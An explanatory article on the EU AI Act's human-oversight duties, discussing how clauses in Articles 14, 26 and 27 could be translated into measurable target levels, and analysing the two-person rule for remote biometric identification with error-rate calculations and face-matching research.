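# Turning the EU AI Act's human-oversight duties into measurable target levels

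## What the AI Act asks of human overseers, and what a target level is

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages that run until August 2028. The Act requires human oversight of AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. A person must be able to follow what such a system does, disregard its output and stop it. The Act almost never specifies how well the person must do this. For example, it uses the word "effectively" but doesn't set a percentage of a scoring tool's mistakes that a bank's loan officers must catch. Auditors, inspectors and the committees that write technical standards need some idea of how much oversight the duty demands to judge whether a given arrangement is good enough.

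### A product law for AI systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, and the bottom level covers the many systems that pose little or no risk. The oversight duties apply to the second-highest level, high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under strict conditions.

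Those conditions take the form of product law. RTR, an Austrian regulator, points out that the Act's roles and terms follow EU product rules in many respects, with medical device law as one model. Before a company can sell a high-risk system, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, a procedure for demonstrating that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 16, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires the company to draw up a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking seen on toys and kettles. Human oversight is one of the requirements the system must meet, alongside others on risk management, data and cybersecurity. The law therefore treats oversight first as a feature of a design. An assessor can check for a stop button before anyone buys the system, but whether people press it at the right moments can be seen only in use, when the Act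 places duties on a second organisation.

The first organisation is the provider, which builds an AI system or commissions someone else to build it, and then brings it to market or puts it into service under its own name. The second is the deployer, such as a bank, hospital or employment office, which uses the system under its authority. Both definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. One organisation can be both. For example, a bank that builds its own credit model and runs it under its own name is also the model's provider, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

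### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* text gives two routes to high-risk status. One is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The laws in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* include those on toys, recreational craft and lifts, and the list also covers medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from this group to a separate part of the annex. An AI safety function in a factory robot will instead have to meet requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law, and those must apply by 2 August 2028.

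The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*).

A credit-scoring tool belongs to the area of essential services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples include a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a score, which then supports a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. *Recital 58* of the Act justifies strictness on the grounds that such scores determine people's access to financial resources and essential services. The area excludes tools that only detect financial fraud or only monitor the bank's credit exposure after it has granted the loan. A credit agency may be the deployer and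 share its scores with a lender, in which case the person best placed to notice a wrong score may not work for the lender that rejects the applicant.

Hiring tools belong to the area of employment. The European Commission's *Employment* examples include a system that compares CVs with a job description and returns scores, a "top 5" or a label such as "high fit". Recruiters can override it, but the Commission still classifies it as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. In a second example, a tool for background checks on applicants, human review is formally part of the process, but in practice the tool's output heavily influences who advances. Having a human review the output therefore does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and the Commission seems to expect that some of this review will be nominal.

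Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk of harm. For example, a tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exception. The worked examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released in May 2026 for comment before adoption, so the classification of borderline cases could still change. Annex III itself lists credit scoring and the filtering of job applications, so their inclusion does not depend on the guidelines.

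### What the provider designs and the deployer organises

The European Commission's *Article 14* text, which incorporates the 2026 amendments, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be commensurate with those risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider must supply a system that enables overseers, the people to whom the deployer assigns oversight, to understand what it can do, interpret its output, notice when something goes wrong, override it and halt it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires a check by two people.

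Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. A recruiter shows this bias by inviting whoever the tool ranks first without opening the other files. "Over-relying" presupposes some right amount of reliance, which depends on how good the system is. A perfect reviewer would accept nearly every score from a credit tool that is right about 98 applicants in 100, but would reject one in five from a tool that is right about 80. Routinely accepting scores is therefore close to ideal with the first tool and a serious failure with the second.

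The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must use the system in line with the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system in operation, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 26 leaves much of the rest to the deployer by preserving its freedom to organise its own resources and activities. Unless the provider's instructions specify a review time, one bank could give its loan officers two minutes per application while another using the same tool gives them twenty.

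### When the duties start to apply

As of December 2026, none of these duties is binding. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the last of them a year later. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the credit tool and the hiring tool, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The recitals of the amending regulation, which set out the lawmakers' reasons, cite two delays. The technical standards that would show providers how to meet the requirements were not ready, nor were alternatives such as official guidance. Member states had also been slow to set up the national authorities that will supervise the rules. According to the October 2026 version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.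 The delay in standards matters for target levels because any officially backed figure for human oversight would most likely appear in a standard.

Once a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that model only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool that goes on sale to private employers in mid-2027 could therefore stay outside the oversight duties as long as its design does not change significantly.

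### Indicator, target level and baseline

People often confuse indicators, baselines and target levels, and distinguishing them first makes the duties easier to quantify. An indicator is a quantity that can be observed repeatedly, such as the share of a tool's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. A baseline is the indicator's value at some past time. A target level is the value the indicator ought to reach, and whoever sets it must be able to justify it.

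Suppose a bank's loan officers review the output of a credit tool. If they corrected 60% of errors in 2024, that figure is a baseline, a record of what happened. A requirement that they correct 85% of errors is a target level, and whoever sets it needs to explain why they chose 85%.

A baseline doesn't show what level would be enough, though it is easily mistaken for a target. If a manager sees 60% and asks for 70% next year, the bank has a figure that looks like a standard but no reason for choosing it. The errors of 2024 may have been so subtle that 60% was close to the best a person could do, or so glaring that 60% was dismal. The figure could also rise to 70% without any better reviewing, if a new version of the tool made mistakes that were easier to spot. A baseline is still useful because it shows how far the bank has to go and gives some hint of whether a proposed target is realistic.

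One way to justify a target level is to work back from the number of wrong scores that can be tolerated. Suppose the tool scores 10,000 applicants a year and gets 500 wrong. Correcting 60% of those errors leaves 200 people with a wrong score, and correcting 85% leaves 75. If the bank or its supervisor can defend 75 a year as the most that anyone should tolerate, the target should be 85%. That target depends on how many errors the tool makes. If it made 1,000, reviewers would have to correct 92.5% to stay within the same limit, and if it made 250, they would need to correct only 70%.

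The hard part is choosing the figure of 75. The bank could weigh reviewers' wages against losses on bad loans, but much of the harm of a wrong refusal falls on the applicant, who has no say in that calculation. A legal duty looks like a more promising source. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act on behalf of applicants as well as banks. It also binds competitors, so a bank that pays for careful review does not lose out to one that spends less, and member states must set penalties for breaches. The purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks, and it requires measures commensurate with them. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which are the quantities needed to calculate a ceiling on uncorrected errors.

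They would also need a view on how much risk is acceptable, and the Act's wording is ambiguous on this. "Minimise", taken alone, could mean reducing uncorrected errors as far as anyone can, while "commensurate" suggests that modest effort is enough when the harm is modest. Lawmakers may also have left the matter open on purpose. When the European Union rewrote the Act's separate duty on AI literacy (staff's general understanding of AI) in 2026, it added that the duty does not oblige anyone to guarantee "any specific level" of literacy in any individual. That sentence does not apply to Articles 14 and 26, so it does not settle the question for oversight, but it shows that lawmakers considered whether to require a level in a neighbouring provision and decided not to.

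So it is unclear whether the oversight duties yield numbers, or at least reasons from which someone could derive them. It is also unclear how long any such number would stay right, since a ceiling of 75 wrong scores required 85% with one version of the tool and 70% with another.

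## Which oversight duties can carry a number

The wording on human oversight in Articles 14, 26 and 27 contains four kinds of demand. A stop function is a condition, which is either present or absent. Interpreting a score correctly is a capability, which a provider can test by showing overseers some scores and checking their answers. Preventing or minimising risk is an intended outcome, so an indicator for it has to count harms or something close to them. Phrases such as "commensurate" and "as appropriate and proportionate" are open qualifiers, which adjust how demanding the other duties are and can't be measured on their own. Sorting the clauses takes some judgement, because a single clause often mixes two kinds of demand.

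### The provider's duties in Article 14

The effective oversight that Article 14(1) requires is a joint capability of the system and the overseer, so inspecting the software alone cannot establish it. The obvious indicator is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, but the clause sets no figure for it. The rate would be measured with people like those who will later do the job.

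In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(2) directs human oversight at risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore meant to catch mistakes that good data and thorough testing have not removed. For a credit tool, a suitable indicator is the number of wrong scores per 10,000 applicants that still take effect after review. The count should include scores that were right until a loan officer changed them, since a wrong refusal does the applicant the same harm whether the tool or the officer caused it.

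The main open-ended term is "commensurate" in Article 14(3). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes a mismatch in the Act between product safety law and fundamental rights law, which helps explain why such a word is hard to quantify. Product safety law treats harm as measurable and compares it with a baseline of acceptable risk, while fundamental rights law weighs what is proportionate and aims to protect the individual as much as possible. An engineer could propose an acceptable rate of dosing errors for an insulin pump, but a discrimination lawyer would hesitate to name an acceptable rate of unlawful rejections for a hiring tool.

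The rest of Article 14(3) is a condition an assessor can check. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider that relies on the deployer can meet much of Article 14 by writing instructions, which makes it harder to say who is responsible if oversight works badly.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities, and those in points (a) and (c) are the easiest to test. Point (a) covers understanding the system and noticing malfunctions. A provider could give trial users a version of the credit tool that mistakes monthly income for yearly income, and record how many notice. Point (c) covers interpreting the output. If a low score can mean either a bad payment history or too little data, a short test would show whether loan officers can tell which.

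Point (b), on remaining aware of automation bias, is harder to measure because awareness is a state of mind, and someone who can define the bias in an exam may still show it at work. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends testing behaviour instead, using a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, flag it and enter the right dose. AESIA advises deployers to run such tests before launch and during training. A hospital could then calculate the percentage of errors each doctor handles correctly, but it would have no official pass mark to compare the results with, because AESIA doesn't set one.

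An indicator based only on point (b) would also be one-sided. Over-reliance is the only bias that Article 14 mentions, but people sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Laux and Ruschemeier think this could encourage providers to design for too many corrections, for example by having the system display doubts about its own output. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep decisions under human control. This is a reconstruction, since the legislative history explains very little, and it fits poorly with the aim of Article 14(2), because wrongly overriding a good score can also violate someone's rights. A target for catching errors therefore also needs a limit on the false-override rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes.

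Points (d) and (e) mostly set pass-or-fail conditions. Point (d) requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". This comes close to a fixed level of 100%, because an override that worked for only 95% of outputs would seem to fall short. Point (e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping time is a further indicator, and an important one for machinery, but the Act sets no limit on it. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five points, so even the override requirement is not quite absolute.

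### The deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27

Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence, training, authority and support, which are different kinds of requirement. Authority is either present or absent, since a loan officer either may overturn a score alone or needs a manager's signature. A test on the tool can measure competence. Training hours are easy to count but show little about what anyone learned, and AESIA recommends an evaluation alongside the training. Support could include time for each case and access to colleagues, but the Article doesn't specify how much is "necessary".

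The word "necessary" gives a bank a way to work out the level of competence required, because the competence must be necessary for something, presumably for overseeing the system effectively. If loan officers who score below 70 on a test about the tool miss most planted errors, while those who score above 70 catch most of them, then 70 is a defensible pass mark. The bank could set a maximum number of cases per hour in the same way.

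Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 and conclude that deployers, too, must make overseers aware of automation bias, as far as they control its causes, which include workload and the working environment. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and they present this as a plausible interpretation rather than settled law.

Monitoring under Article 26(5) can reveal faults that case-by-case review misses. For example, an officer who checks one application at a time may never notice that the tool scores self-employed people too low. One possible indicator is the time from the first sign of a serious risk until the deployer suspends the system and reports the problem. The Act requires the report "without undue delay" but gives no figure.

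Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a financial institution such as a bank fulfils much of this monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. Any figure for a bank's monitoring would probably have to come from those rules. The exception does not cover Article 26(2), so the AI Act still requires the bank to have competent overseers.

Article 26(6) sets a firm minimum of six months for keeping logs, but this number concerns the evidence about oversight rather than the oversight itself. A bank whose officers approve everything can keep perfect logs. Six months is also short for a credit tool, because a loan may take years to go bad and until then nobody can tell that the score was wrong. The clause does require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which could mean a longer one. AESIA recommends that the system record both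 what it proposed and what the person finally decided. Without the person's decision, a bank couldn't calculate even the override rate, the share of all outputs that its officers change. Article 26 also sets a time limit of 48 hours for police to request authorisation for certain biometric searches.

*Article 27* also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of tools for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool. One of the assessment's six required elements is a description of how the deployer implements the oversight measures in the system's instructions. A bank can meet this requirement with a description that contains no figures.

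Two other elements are more promising. The deployer must state how often it intends to use the system, and which specific harms threaten which groups of people. Someone could use those entries to estimate how many people uncorrected errors would affect. The deployer must submit the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, on a template that the Commission's AI Office must develop. If the template had a field for the expected detection rate, the authority could compare one bank with another. Article 27 does not require such a field, and its 2026 amendments only made it easier to reuse material from a data protection impact assessment.

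| Clause | Kind | Who must comply | Candidate indicator | Unit | Does the Act fix a level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) effective oversight | Capability | Provider | Wrong outputs that trial overseers correct | % | No |
| 14(2) prevent or minimise risks | Aim | Provider | Wrong results that take effect after review | Per 10,000 decisions | No |
| 14(3) commensurate measures | Open qualifier | Provider | None of its own | – | No |
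| 14(4)(a) understand and monitor | Capability | Provider | Planted malfunctions that overseers notice | % | No |
| 14(4)(b) awareness of automation bias | Capability | Provider | Wrong outputs accepted by people who get the same cases right unaided | % | No |
| 14(4)(c) interpret output | Capability | Provider | Outputs that overseers explain correctly | % | No |
| 14(4)(d) disregard or override | Condition | Provider | Override available for every output | Yes/no | In effect, yes |
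| 14(4)(e) stop | Condition | Provider | Working stop procedure; time to safe state | Yes/no; seconds | Presence only |
| 26(2) competence and training | Capability | Deployer | Overseers who pass a test on the system | % | No |
| 26(2) authority | Condition | Deployer | Overseers may override without approval | Yes/no | Presence only |
| 26(2) necessary support | Open qualifier | Deployer | Cases per overseer | Per hour | No |
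| 26(5) monitoring | Condition | Deployer | Time from first sign of risk to suspension | Hours | No |
| 26(6) logs | Condition | Deployer | Length of storage | Months | Yes, at least six |
| 27(1)(e) description of oversight | Condition | Certain deployers | Description in the assessment | Yes/no | Presence only |

In these clauses, the Act sets levels only for the presence of something or a length of time, and none for how well overseers perform.

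### Accuracy levels under Article 15

The rules on accuracy differ in that they require the provider to name a figure, though the Act doesn't set one here either. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and metrics. If the supplier of a credit tool declares that 95% of its scores are right, a bank can compare that with a rival's 97%, and an inspector can check whether it is true.

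Article 15 also instructs the Commission to work with measurement specialists to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 14 has no equivalent of either provision. The supplier must declare that its tool gets five scores in 100 wrong, but not how many of those five errors a trained loan officer would catch.

One could infer that lawmakers knew how to require a declared level and chose not to for oversight, which is a fair argument against reading a compulsory figure into Article 14. A more practical explanation is that a provider can measure accuracy on its own test data, whereas detection depends partly on the deployer's staff and working conditions. If that was the reason, a provider could still declare a detection rate for stated conditions, and a supervisor could still ask how the provider knows that its oversight measures work.

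Work on checking compliance shows a similar split. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods for verifying them. It separates the methods into controls, which examine processes, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven methods for Article 15 are tests, such as stress testing and checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its performance. All seven methods for human oversight are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time and that nobody can alter the logs unnoticed. A system could pass both checks even if its operators accepted every output.

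Oversight may still be testable. Buscemi and colleagues present their list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. One of the seven controls, assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, would make more sense as a test. AESIA's forced errors are one way to run it.

### The 2026 rewrite of the AI literacy duty

Article 4, on AI literacy, originally included a level. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The 2026 regulation replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of literacy, and added a sentence that rules out any guaranteed level for an individual.

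Even under the old duty, employers had no obligation to measure what their employees knew, according to AESIA's questions and answers on it. *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page on the new version, says that the Act does not prescribe any standard training.

Opponents of target levels can argue from this history that a court should be slow to find an unwritten level in Article 14, since lawmakers reopened the Act and removed the word "level" from a duty about human abilities. The change might even affect overseers directly. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, overseers need the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". If employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of literacy, they may not have to ensure any particular level of competence in their overseers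 either.

The wording of the amendment gives this argument little support. The new sentence begins with "This obligation", which confines it to the duty in Article 4. The European Union also left Articles 14, 15 and 26 unchanged. Its stated reasons for the amendment concern the breadth of the literacy duty. It said that stringent obligations did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that they burdened smaller companies in particular. Article 4 applies even to a bakery that uses a chatbot, while Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Cabral (2025) made a similar distinction before the amendment, writing that overseers need specialised knowledge of the system they oversee, while the literacy duty requires more general knowledge.

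The opposite argument, that lawmakers must have wanted levels in Article 14 because they disclaimed them in Article 4, is just as weak. They may not have considered the question. The rewrite of Article 4 does make targets for individual overseers harder to defend. A supervisor who demanded a fixed exam score from every overseer under Article 26(2) would face the objection that lawmakers had just rejected individual guarantees for a closely related skill. A detection rate for a bank's whole review process largely avoids that objection, because it measures how well the process works.

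### Whether "effectively overseen" requires a result

Suppose a provider sells a hiring tool with an override button, a clear manual and a warning about automation bias. The recruiters who use it correct one in ten of its errors. Whether the provider has complied with Article 14 depends on whether the article requires that recruiters actually correct errors or only that they be able to.

On the enablement reading, the provider has probably complied. Overseers must be "enabled" to do the things listed in Article 14(4), the system must be one that people "can" oversee (Article 14(1)), and oversight "shall aim" to reduce risk (Article 14(2)). None of this wording guarantees that anyone will catch an error. This reading also matches what each organisation controls. Psychologists link automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and interface design. The provider controls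 the interface and the instructions, while the employer chooses the recruiters and decides how many files they must review in a day.

Laux and Ruschemeier discuss this argument as it applies to the duty on automation bias, and reject it. They hold that the word "effectively" makes effectiveness the legal standard. They argue that the requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether the measures against over-reliance worked. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy.

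On the result reading, the provider has to show that oversight works. The Act's definition of conformity assessment supports this reading because its key word is "demonstrating" (Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider that has never watched anyone oversee its tool would struggle to demonstrate that people can oversee it effectively.

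A comparison with data protection law supports the same conclusion. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) contrasts it with Article 14 of the AI Act by distinguishing two roles a person can have in a decision. In a constitutive role, the person must contribute before any decision can be made. In a corrective role, the person can stop or change the outcome of a process that otherwise runs by itself. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, is about whether a human was present, and that a recruiter who clicks "approve" on every ranking could satisfy it. They take Article 14 to be about whether the human was an effective overseer, which this recruiter was not.

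The contrast is less sharp in the case law. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, the test is whether the lender's final decision rests decisively on the score, even if the person responsible has the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a bank can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A loan officer who rightly accepts 98 of 100 scores from an excellent tool might meet any sensible target under Article 14 of the AI Act, but the same rate of agreement could count against the bank under Article 22 of the GDPR.

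Baum and Laux also support the result reading less firmly than their contrast suggests. They state that they do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to "substantially reduce" its risks. An organisation can provide both the preparation and the position, so much of the definition concerns enablement. They also acknowledge that there is no ground truth for what counts as safe enough.

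A poor result is hard to prove in any case. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, and that re-running the review process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention.

Sometimes nobody can say for certain which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that states its hiring tool selects candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool then selects for interview three of the ten women and four of the ten men who apply. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's limit, yet an overseer may still judge the selection fair. The provider's statistic does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law, where context has mattered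 more than statistics. Without agreement on which selections were unfair, no one can calculate what share of them the overseer caught.

The text of Article 14 supports a position between the two readings. Article 14(4) is expressly meant to implement the three paragraphs before it, so its list of things overseers must be enabled to do is a means to effective oversight and can't lower the standard in Article 14(1). But Article 14(1) concerns what the design makes possible. A provider can demonstrate that before sale by testing the system on cases where the right answer is known, with trial overseers who have the training and time specified in the provider's instructions. It is hard to see how the provider could also be responsible if an employer later halves the review time. The phrase "shall aim to" in Article 14(2) is also too weak to guarantee that harm stays below a ceiling.

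For the hiring tool, it matters why the recruiters missed nine errors in ten. If overseers in a trial did equally badly under good conditions, the design probably fails Article 14(1), even if the manual is clear. If they caught most of the errors, the employer is more likely to be at fault, as it may not have given its recruiters the training and support that Article 26(2) requires.

The instructions for use connect the two sets of duties. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow them, and Article 26(3) lets deployers decide how to organise the measures that the provider has indicated. A provider could state that trial overseers caught 85% of errors when given ten minutes per file, and specify ten minutes as an oversight measure. That would give the employer a level and the conditions for reaching it, much as Article 15 already does for accuracy. The Act does not oblige providers to include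 this, and they have a commercial incentive to leave it out, because a tool that needs ten minutes of review per file saves the buyer less money.

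## The two-person rule for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) contains the only number in the Act's article on human oversight. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another bodily trait, at least two people must confirm the identification before the deployer acts on it. An inspector can check this by counting names in a log, which is much easier than judging whether oversight was "effective". However, the rule sets only how many people must check a match, not how good they must be at spotting a wrong one.

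### Identifying people at a distance

Suppose a railway station uses remote biometric identification. A camera outside films everyone who walks past, and software turns each face into a set of measurements, compares them with those of 5,000 people on a watchlist, and sends an alert when two faces are similar enough. Recital 17, on Mishcon de Reya's site, describes remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This applies whatever technology is used, so a system that recognises people by their voice or gait could count too.

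A passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo stored in their passport. The Act calls this one-to-one comparison biometric verification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the high-risk category for remote identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The two-person rule therefore doesn't apply to the gate.

One reason for treating the camera more strictly is that it makes many more comparisons per person. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100 million comparisons. The gate makes one comparison per traveller, so an impostor has one chance in 100 million of getting through. The camera makes 5,000 comparisons per passer-by, so it wrongly flags about one passer-by in 20,000, or five people a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers. The traveller at the gate also knows about the check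 and can protest at once, while a passer-by may not know the camera has checked them.

The two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification systems. Hallitus' *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* (2026), a draft bill from the Finnish government, summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on which systems qualify. The system's purpose must be biometric identification, the person must not be actively involved, and the system must compare the person's biometric data with a reference database. Software that follows a red jacket from one camera to the next would not qualify, because it uses no biometric data.

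### What the rule requires

Under the European Commission's text of Article 14(5), the provider's oversight measures must ensure that the deployer takes "no action or decision" on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Either person can therefore block action on a match by refusing to confirm it.

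Read literally, "no action" covers even an officer asking a passer-by's name, because the wording sets no threshold of seriousness. Two people would have to study the match in the few seconds before the passer-by disappears into the crowd. A police force could object that lawmakers were not worried about polite questions.

The word "ensure" is stronger than the "enabled" and "shall aim to" found elsewhere in Article 14. Here the Act does require a result, but only that two confirmations take place, whether or not they are correct. A provider could meet this requirement with a software lock that withholds an alert from officers on the street until two user accounts have approved it.

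The most important word is probably "separately". It could mean two acts of approval, each with its own click, or, on a stronger reading, two judgements, each formed without knowledge of the other. Recital 73 gives some support to the weaker reading. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

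The strong reading fits the purpose of the rule better. The recital justifies the rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match, and a colleague who approves whatever the operator has approved does nothing to prevent incorrect matches. Article 14(5) also requires each person to have "verified" the match, which is hard to do without looking at the faces. Still, the article does not expressly forbid showing the second reviewer the first reviewer's answer, so a deployer that does this can plausibly argue that it complies.

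The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who took part in verifying the results. An inspector could check that each match has two names beside it. But the logs don't have to include what each reviewer answered, how long they looked, or whether they had already seen a colleague's answer. If a police force logs only the minimum, nobody can tell from the logs how often its reviewers disagree, and if they never do, the second review may add nothing.

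The recital also gives no reason for requiring two people rather than three. It does explain why one person is too few, so the number is not entirely arbitrary, but it sets no error rate that two reviewers should achieve.

### How much protection a second reviewer adds

Suppose the system flags someone who is not on the watchlist, and each reviewer has a probability *q* of wrongly confirming the match. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, both confirm it with probability *q*². In practice errors tend to coincide, and the correlation *r* measures how much. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always make the same mistakes.

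To include *r*, give each reviewer a score of 1 for a wrong confirmation and 0 otherwise. Each score has an average of *q* and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The probability that both reviewers score 1 equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which is *r* times the variance:

P(both confirm a false match) = *q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

Adding a second reviewer also means that more true matches are rejected, because either reviewer can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and their errors are independent, both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the police lose 19%. The table shows both effects for reviewers who each confirm 20% of false matches, assuming the same correlation for both kinds of error.

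| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 1 | 20% | 10% |

All three arrangements use the number of people Article 14(5) requires. In the most effective one, the second person removes four-fifths of the wrong confirmations that a single reviewer would let through, and in the least effective, the second person changes nothing. The protection depends on how skilled and independent the two people are, which the number alone does not measure.

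Reviewers' skill can matter more than their number. Although only the pair would comply with the law, a single reviewer who confirms 5% of false matches would let through fewer than two reviewers who each confirm 20%, if the correlation between the pair's errors is above about 0.06.

Some correlation between the reviewers' errors is unavoidable, even if they sit in separate rooms. Suppose half of all false matches are obvious, so that nobody confirms them, and the other half are lookalikes that each reviewer confirms 40% of the time. Each reviewer still confirms 20% of false matches overall. Both confirm a lookalike with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they both confirm 8% of all false matches, twice the 4% that full independence would give. The correlation is 0.25, entirely because the same faces are hard for everyone. Face recognition software probably makes this worse, since it flags strangers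 who resemble someone on the list.

The formula also assumes that adding a colleague doesn't change how carefully each reviewer looks. If each reviewer relaxes because someone else will check, and *q* rises from 20% to 30%, then at a correlation of 0.5 the pair confirms 19.5% of false matches, almost the same as the 20% that one careful reviewer confirms alone.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

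Matching strangers' faces is harder than it looks, perhaps because most people are good at recognising friends even in bad photographs. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested passport officers, who compared photos with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. The officers did no better than students in a second test, and no better than the general public on a standard face-matching test. Some officers were very accurate, but this was unrelated to their length of experience or training.

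For two such officers checking a false match, the formula gives a joint error of about 2% if their errors are independent and about 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. These figures are rough guides, since a passport desk is calmer than a street and a live face gives more information than a camera still. The finding about experience applies more directly. Article 14(5) requires both "necessary competence" and "training", and a deployer has to test people to demonstrate their competence because training certificates don't establish it.

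*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), by White, Dunn and colleagues, tested a task closer to an alert. Participants looked at lists of candidates that software had picked from a large database of passport photos and decided whether the target was among them. They got more than half of the adult cases wrong. Passport officers who used the system every day performed about as well as students, while specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Error rates from a list of several faces don't translate directly into *q* for a single pair, but they suggest that faces preselected by software are unusually hard to match and that specially trained examiners make fewer mistakes with them.

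*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) compared professionals, students and software on difficult face pairs. Each participant's score was the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more similar than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.93 for forensic examiners and 0.68 for students. Averaging several examiners' ratings raised accuracy further, which is good evidence that a second opinion can help when people form it independently.

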